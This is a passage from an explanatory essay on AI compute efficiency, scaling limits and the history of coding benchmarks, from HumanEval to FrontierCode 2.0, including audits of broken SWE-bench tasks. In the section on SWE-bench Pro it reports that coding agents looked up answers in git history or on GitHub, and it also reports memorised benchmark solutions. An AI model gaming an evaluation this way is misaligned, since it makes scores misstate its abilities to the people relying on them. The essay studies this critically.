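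The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has also fallen, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute required halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After three years, the same result would take a sixth of the original compute at the slow end of the range and less than a hundredth at the fast end.

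Anthropic made such savings a central argument of its stock-market launch in November 2026. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Tom Brown as saying that a "compute multiplier" of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. A slide attributed to the investor presentation plots the pre-training multiplier for code from July 2024 to October 2026 on a logarithmic axis, where a constant rate of improvement would be a straight line. Jacob Coxon, who says he left Anthropic partly because of the slide, reads the curve as bending upwards, which would mean that efficiency is improving at an increasing rate.

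The slide is weak evidence. Its vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points are based on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thinks the footnote leaves the chart with no information, while a former Anthropic engineer calls it routine legal wording. Infobae also cites a site that could not independently confirm where the slide came from. Anthropic's offering document mentions a more than fourfold rise in "compute efficiency" from early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, but that figure measures revenue per unit of compute and is unrelated to training.

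Finding more efficient training methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in autumn 2025 that companies were using a lot of their compute to test training recipes. Counting only the final training run therefore understates the compute needed for a gain.

AI systems might make further gains easier to achieve by doing more of the research. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from greater use of AI in research and development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra research labour can speed up progress without an immediate shortage of compute for experiments. He thinks a shortage could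 still slow progress later, particularly if some of the best algorithms emerge only in very large training runs.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused the doubling in Anthropic's pace in late 2025. In a November 2026 comment in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he observes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in pace, in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. He asks why Anthropic's doubling should not be the same effect of large-scale reasoning RL, arriving later. The faster pace lasted in both cases, so RL seems to have given more than a single jump. By Ord's arithmetic, that pace could last only as long as RL compute kept multiplying, which was easy from a small base.

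### Does method matter more than scale?

Figures for individual models suggest that the final training runs at some leading companies have grown surprisingly little. According to leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis and cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can do at most 312 trillion operations per second. If the chips did useful work at a third of that rate, the run took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly 25 times as much.

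According to IT之家, Jared Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and many of them far less. So a typical Claude model of 2026 took less than five times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, and less than a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, but Kaplan's statement is consistent with earlier figures. In 2025 Anthropic told Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a passage by Mollick quoted in Simon Willison (2025). Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer.

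Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues against scaling partly by pointing to small models that outperform much larger ones. In her examples, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, each with about 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B. She credits methods that add little training compute, such as instruction fine-tuning, chain-of-thought reasoning, letting a model look up documents, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

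Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, however, and this changes how some of the examples compare. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to $7\times10^{23}$ FLOP. BLOOM was trained on only 366 billion tokens, which took about $4\times10^{23}$ FLOP, so Llama 3 8B used nearly twice the training compute of the larger model it beat. Falcon, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, so that example still supports Hooker's point. Distillation also complicates her argument, because the larger model has to be trained first.

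Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

If Hooker is right, forecasters have been giving the wrong reason for progress, but progress need not slow down. Scores rose just as much whether bigger runs or better methods caused the rise, and a forecast that simply extends the scores can be made without knowing which. But that forecast becomes harder to defend, because a company can plan a tenfold increase in compute and estimate the result with a scaling law, while no comparable law predicts when somebody will invent the next method like chain-of-thought reasoning. The case for continued gains would then rest on researchers' record of finding such methods, which is real evidence but much less exact than a fitted curve.

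### Text, chips, power and money

Companies plan much larger training runs even with better methods. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he did not expect a pre-training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, before 2027.

Such a run would use up a large part of the available text. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and about 180 trillion at 200 tokens per parameter, which gives a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Another tenfold increase in compute at the higher ratio would require more than the whole stock, so developers would have to repeat text, buy private data or generate more text with models.

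Chips were the tighter limit in 2025. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year, and a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. The company also needed chips for its customers and experiments. You thought it unrealistic to train a model a hundred times larger every two years, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. Doing so every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible.

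Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, which is roughly fivefold a year. Much of that growth drew on existing resources, including factories that made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Second Thoughts expects some of these advantages to run out. New hardware also takes time to install. Nesov, who analyses chip supply on the same forums, expects companies to finish most of their Rubin Ultra installations only in 2029, though Nvidia announced the system for 2027.

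Electricity needs grow with the number of chips. According to Transformer, a training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would take 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips several months. With servers and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the run would need about 1.1 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, which reduces the power needed for a given run, but each larger run still needs more.

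Money sets a more definite limit on tenfold increases. Buntz cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will invest about $7.6 trillion in AI chips, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031, or about $1.3 trillion a year. If a company's largest training run cost $1 billion today, two tenfold increases would bring the cost to $100 billion, which is imaginable for a company like Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in one funding round. A third would bring it to $1 trillion, most of the whole industry's average annual investment under that estimate. Cheaper hardware would delay that point by a few years.

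Ord himself explains that investors might keep paying because a model's value may rise much faster than its test scores. A model that could do half of all human work, for example, would justify almost any training cost. Costs then keep growing exponentially for as long as the revenue from each generation of models is enough to fund the next.

Companies could also stop before they reach any of these limits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a shared limit on loss. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Kaplan has since suggested that companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. These are proposals so far. As thezvi notes, Anthropic cautioned investors in a filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

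## What happened to each generation of coding benchmarks?

The argument for continued progress also rests on the record of coding benchmarks. Since 2021, the tasks in the tests that AI companies quote most often have gone from writing one short function to changing a large program well enough that its maintainers would accept the change. The table lists the main benchmarks, with an early and a later score where both exist.

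| Benchmark | What the model does | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | Writes one short Python function; 164 tasks | 28.8% (Codex, 2021) | 90.2% (GPT-4o, May 2024) |
| SWE-bench (2023) | Repairs real Python projects; 2,294 tasks | 2.0% (Claude 2, October 2023) | 16% (GPT-4o, August 2024) |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | The same, on 500 tasks that experts had checked | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 80.9% (February 2026) |
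| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | Makes longer changes in several programming languages; 731 public tasks | 23.3% (2025) | 80.3% (eight months later) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (2026) | Completes detailed technical assignments in a command-line terminal | | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026) |
| FrontierCode 1.0 (June 2026) | Writes changes that a maintainer would merge; 150 tasks | 51.8% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | |
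| FrontierCode 1.1 (2026) | The same, on a revised set | | 54.6% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (October 2026) | The same, with larger changes and stricter criteria; 132 tasks | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Alibaba's editing test (November 2026) | Carries out requests on which users had struggled with AI tools; 273 tasks | 26.4% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | |

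The tasks change from one test to the next, and sometimes between versions with the same name, so the rows don't form one curve. The software around the models changed too. Codex and Claude 2 wrote their answers without tools, while later models could open files, run the code and correct their mistakes.

### From single functions to whole projects

In HumanEval, which OpenAI published with Codex, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a short description, and writes the rest. A program then tests the function on several inputs. In the first problem, the function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, so OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand instead of taking them from there.

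On HumanEval, OpenAI reported 28.8% for Codex in 2021, 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 90.2% for GPT-4o in May 2024. That left only 16 problems unsolved, and a two-point difference between models came to about three problems. HumanEval also leaves out most of what programmers do, such as reading existing code and working out which file contains a bug.

Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023 to test models on existing software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task is based on a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge into the code. The model gets the issue and the project as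 it stood before the fix.

A solution counts only if it passes every test in two hidden sets. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Those in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to confirm that the fix has not broken anything else. When the benchmark appeared, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks.

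SWE-bench's tasks and solutions were public on GitHub, so models could have seen them in training, a risk that HumanEval's hand-written problems were meant to avoid. But SWE-bench was first replaced because some tests rejected correct fixes, some task descriptions were too vague, and some tests failed only because of how the computer was set up. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

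With the same agent software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. The score doubled because the tasks changed. The reviewers may have removed some hard tasks along with the faulty ones, so the faults may not explain the whole difference. Part of the rise from 2% in 2023 to 80.9% in 2026 came from this change in tasks rather than from better models.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

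By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem that an engineer had flagged.

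Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). OpenAI judged these problems extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person to solve.

About 49 of the 82 tasks had tests that were too narrow, because they accepted only one way of writing the solution. One of these tasks asks the model to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagram generator reads type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the import breaks before any tests run.

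In about 26 other tasks, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, in which a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution $x=0$. The original pull request fixed that bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug described but failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

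The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, though the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the audit was likely to find mostly tests that were too strict. Tests that accept wrong code would mostly be among the tasks o3 had passed.

The faulty tasks may help to explain why published figures for early 2026 disagree. Stanford University's AI Index put performance on SWE-bench at nearly 100%, while OpenAI gave the best score as 80.9%. OpenAI's number is the better figure for the plain pass rate in February 2026. "Nearly 100%" makes more sense as a share of something smaller than the full 500 tasks. If the 82 faulty tasks were unsolvable, the noise ceiling (the highest meaningful score) would be 83.6%, and 80.9% is 97% of that. The AI Index has also often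 charted results as a percentage of human performance, which would raise the figure in a similar way. A later model could have a higher raw score, but one near 100% would be suspicious because the model would have to pass dozens of tests that reject correct solutions.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the answers during training. It first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's chain of thought includes the idea that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

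OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given each task's description, tests and reference fix, and could adapt its questions to the answers over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model revealed each time. When it appeared to have revealed a lot, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

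All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote a Django fix with the right file, function and new line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the code that another fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, produced details of both the problem and the solution.

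This is strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model remembered or how much that raised its score. The published evidence therefore does not fully support OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, although the numbers are compatible with it. The last six points of progress amount to 30 tasks, about as many as the near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, but earlier models may have solved some of those too.

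OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete reference fix for any Pro task.

### SWE-bench Pro and the effect of agent software

The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from the history of real projects, like its predecessors, but with longer tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, describes the public set as 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, while the rise from 33.2% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified had taken about eighteen months.

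Part of a rise like this can come from the harness. CAIS tested several models with Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and retested OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI.

| Model | Developer's own figure | Codex CLI | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
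| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, scores higher with Codex CLI than the full GPT-5.4 does with the plain command line. For the older GPT-5, CAIS found a gap of 25% between the two harnesses. If the 23.3% came from a simple harness and the 80.3% from a developer's own, much of the difference could come from the harness rather than the models. A developer's own harness doesn't always produce the higher score, though, since Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CAIS's set-up than in Anthropic's.

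CAIS also caught models looking up the answers. Programmers save the versions of a project in a system called git, and the standard set-up for such tests left the full history on the test computer, including the versions saved after the bug was fixed. A model could search this history for the fix or download the repaired code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that the official version of the benchmark might still have the loophole and that stronger models might find others.

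### The second audit

In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its original project, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

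Most of the faults fell into four types. Two of these, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are what the first audit called narrow and wide tests. The pylint and SymPy tasks are examples.

Low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, people with an invitation should be able to register without giving an email address. The tests always supply an email address, so a solution that still requires one passes.

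A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made its "is not one of" rule behave like "is one of". A Pro task includes tests from that time. They check whether 3 is not one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and pass only if the result is "false", so a model that follows the written requirements fails.

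OpenAI attributes many of these problems to the source of the tasks. People wrote the issues and pull requests for one another, often after long discussions, and the tests were intended to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

### How can a model score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken?

If broken tasks were always impossible, no model could score above about 70%. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

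Lax tests account for some of these passes. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. If the model passed all of these and every sound task, it would still need 36 of the other 180 broken tasks to reach its score. If it passed all 69 but only 90% of the sound tasks, it would need about 84 of the 180, or nearly half.

A model could pass some of those by guessing well. If a strict test requires the name `get_annotation`, a model might choose that name anyway, because it learned naming habits from the same public code as the maintainers. Partial memory would also help, because a model would need to remember only the name, not the whole fix, to pass. In some runs, models may have looked up the solution, as CAIS observed. OpenAI has not published how much each contributed.

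The broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise in scores. At the start, the best model passed 170 tasks. Even if all of these were sound, it had solved at most 35% of the sound tasks. Eight months later, the best model passed 587. Even if these included all 249 broken tasks, it had solved at least 338 sound ones, or 70% of the sound tasks. The share of sound tasks solved therefore at least roughly doubled.

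This calculation assumes that every task the audit did not identify as broken is sound, and it can't separate better models from better harnesses or remembered solutions. But it rules out that the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came mainly from models learning to pass faulty tests. The audit casts more doubt on comparisons between models that score around 80%, where a difference of a few points may depend on which model guesses the hidden names more often.

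### Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE

Other tests had already begun to compete with the SWE-bench family before the second audit. One was Terminal-Bench, in which the model works in a command-line terminal and a program checks what it has built. Terminal-Bench had reached version 4.0 by September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* included it among that model's headline results.

In one version 4.0 task, the model must write a replacement for the part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that decides whether two networks have the same structure. The replacement must give the same answers as the original and run at least 5,000 times faster on networks of 300 points. The instructions explain in detail which features to include or leave out and what the hidden tests will measure. This avoids the unstated requirements that spoiled many SWE-bench tasks, but people rarely write such thorough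 instructions for a colleague.

Scores on detailed tasks can be poor predictors of performance on vaguer ones. According to IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late October 2026, at 67%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which gives much less guidance, it scored 25.5%, far behind the leaders.

DeepSWE, another newer test, requires larger code changes than FrontierCode. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a study of coding sessions with simulated users, found a large difference between two models on it. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 57.1% of the sampled DeepSWE tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed none, despite passing 65.4% of a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks. The two samples are small, with 54 tasks in total, and the percentages fit a split of 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks and 28 DeepSWE tasks. The study also counts technical errors and tasks that never ran as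 failures, so Sonnet's zero may partly reflect runs that did not finish.

Newer tests can quickly lose room for improvement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores on FrontierSWE v2, another test of coding agents, of 56.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 69.9% for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about ten weeks later. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%.

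### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made its benchmark harder by raising the standard a solution must meet. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that earlier benchmarks check only whether code works, and that models now need to show they can write good code. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and specified what they would require before merging a solution.

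Some of the requirements are ordinary tests and style checks. Others limit how many files or lines the model may change. If the model writes its own tests, they must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. A language model can adapt the tests to the names in the submitted code, so that solutions aren't rejected over a function name, as happened in the pylint task. A language model also judges qualities such as readability, which adds a source of error that older benchmarks didn't have.

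The maintainers mark the most important requirements as blockers. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and one that meets them all receives a weighted share of the points for everything it got right. A score of 45% therefore means at least 45% of the solutions met every blocker, because some of those will have lost points for style.

In one task from a C++ project, the model must send all warning messages through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and then printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero, although it would pass a normal test of the program's output.

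FrontierCode deliberately enforces requirements that the prompt leaves out, which OpenAI's auditors counted as a fault. Whether such a requirement is fair depends on whether a competent programmer could infer it. Nobody could infer `get_annotation` from the pylint task, but a careful reader might see why a warning should go through one function from start to finish. Each task's author looks for overly rigid criteria by trying to write a valid solution that differs from the reference. Another check is to try to pass with deliberately bad code. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-bench Pro, though this is Cognition's own measurement. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which reduces contamination but also prevents outsiders from auditing them as they did with SWE-bench.

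The first results depended heavily on which tasks were included. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50.

By October, Cognition had already updated the benchmark to version 1.1 and then replaced that with version 2.0. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the model should find and fix both.

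| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

All eight models scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on version 2.0, and Kimi K3 scored more than 26 points lower. Version 1.1 had stopped separating the best models from the rest, even though no model had come close to 100% on it.

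How far ahead the leading models appear to be therefore depends on the test. IT之家 reports a similar effect in Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 in a new version. That version put most of the weight on long practical tasks and on questions that are private or have hidden answers. Some results also differ between testers. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, while Cognition gives it 19.3%, perhaps because Artificial Analysis tested a newer release of the model.

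In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型* lists it ahead of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 41.1%. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says the two score within half a point of each other on FrontierCode 2.0, with Sol costing about a fifth as much per task.

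### Requests that users had trouble with

Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities built their test from real requests to coding agents. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that the researchers started with 37,463 requests from 26,314 sessions. They looked for signs of trouble, such as users rephrasing a request several times or undoing the agent's changes by hand. Experts chose 273 of these tasks and wrote 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria for them, an average of eight or nine per task. To grade a solution, the researchers run the changed application in a browser and inspect its code. They also check separately for features that only appear to work.

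| Model | Criteria met, on average | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% |

GPT-6 Astra met more than two thirds of the criteria but completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Some gap is inevitable because completing a task requires meeting all its criteria, as with the 20-step tasks discussed earlier. If the model had an independent 69.9% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete a task with eight or nine criteria only about 5% of the time. The actual rate is about five times that, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain tasks, where the model misses several criteria at once.

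*GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test in which models build video games, shows the same gap. GPT-6 Astra passed more than 92% of the checks in every category but completed only 26 of the 47 games (55.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol's average on one main group of checks was within two percentage points of GPT-6 Astra's, but it completed five fewer games.

In the Alibaba test, Astra did worst on changes that ran through a whole project, completing 17.9% of those tasks. It completed 41% of the smaller edits that involved images, recordings or documents. All ten models did worse when a request combined three or four kinds of change than when it involved one or two.

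The researchers picked the tasks because AI tools had given users trouble with them, so GPT-6 Astra's 26.4% does not estimate how often it succeeds at ordinary programming requests. Easy requests are missing, and a model that handled every common request well could still score poorly. The selection also makes the score hard to compare with SWE-bench scores, because SWE-bench tasks come from repairs that human programmers had completed.

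## What can be inferred when one benchmark after another saturates?

HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro each stopped being useful for comparing the best models, the last within a year. This is evidence of rapid progress only if the models had nearly solved each test and each test was much harder than the one before. Researchers have studied both conditions, mostly in 2026.

### When is a benchmark saturated?

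Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks from many fields, including programming. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score close to the highest level anyone has seen on it. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, with the gap that chance could produce:

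$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The denominator of $R$ is the standard error of the gap, which reflects how much the gap depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. An index near 1 means the top five models are too close to tell apart.

Suppose the best model solves 80.9% of 500 tasks and the fifth best solves 79.0%, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. At the default setting, $\alpha=0.5$, the formula treats the 500 tasks as if there were only 22 (the square root of 500). The standard error is then 12 points, much larger than the gap, so the index is 0.98, which Akhtar and colleagues would call very high saturation. If the formula uses all 500 tasks ($\alpha=1$), the standard error is 2.5 points and the index is 0.57, which they would call moderate. The gap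 is not statistically significant in either case, because it would have to be about twice the standard error.

The default is a practical compromise, chosen because the benchmarks range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. With the full number of items, the largest benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated. But the default makes the standard error much larger than ordinary sampling theory would. On a 500-task test with scores around 80%, the benchmark still counts as highly saturated when the fifth model is seven points behind the first. With the full number of tasks, the gap would have to be below about 1.5 points for the benchmark to count as highly saturated.

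By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, including 14 that are very highly saturated. Using the full number of tasks instead leaves the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stay in the same category. This change can only lower the index, so it would reduce the number of highly saturated benchmarks. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are exhausted.

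Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping test data private, but only four of their benchmarks were private. Even if privacy made no difference, four benchmarks would include at most one highly saturated benchmark about a third of the time, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula divides by the standard error, which is smaller for larger tests. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but that simple trend was not statistically significant.

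Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if the top models are tied well below the ceiling. This matters for the argument about progress because models may all be stuck on a stagnated benchmark, whereas they may have mastered a saturated one. The index can't distinguish the two cases because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. For example, a 500-task test on which five models score between 29% and 30% would have an index of 0.99. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnated, and a new method could spread the scores out again.

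### Ties at the top of the leaderboard

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to tell saturation from stagnation. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined the benchmark's official September 2026 leaderboard in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. The top ten agents (models together with their harnesses) were within 3.6 points of one another, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points.

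Each of the ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, but together they solved 91%. Dong and colleagues conclude that the benchmark stopped ranking agents before it ran out of solvable tasks. But the 91% figure is generous. It exceeds the 83.6% noise ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit, so the agents must have passed at least 37 of the faulty tasks between them. Ten agents also have ten chances at each task. If each had an independent 20% chance of passing a task, at least one would pass it 89% of the time.

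Errors in the tests are larger than the differences in score between neighbouring agents on the leaderboard. When other researchers strengthened the tests, the median agent lost 17.7% of its passes. The loss varied by about two percentage points between agents, while neighbours are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The stronger tests reduced the group that could not be told apart from the leader from 23 of the top 30 agents to five, but they did not give a reliable order for the rest.

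Articles on benchmarks still rarely use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 such articles in which only 16% did.

### What pass/fail grading hides

Some ties come from the way a benchmark turns a result into a score. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time, checks that it is below a threshold, and discards the number. A query that barely meets the threshold gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster.

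Dong and colleagues compared contest scores with pass/fail grades on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns more points. By contest score, the top ten models fall into three distinguishable groups. When the researchers gave each model a pass for matching the median human contestant, the top ten formed a single group, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and the pass/fail grades did not record by how much.

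Saturated benchmarks are usually replaced with harder ones. On ALE-Bench, a harder test could require models to match the contest winner. This requirement separated the newest models into two groups, but 89% of the models from 2025 or earlier scored zero on every contest. The change shifted the range of ability that the test could measure but did not widen it. The experiment used the same contests throughout, so it did not test the effect of the new tasks that a real successor would add.

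Dong and colleagues propose a graded score:

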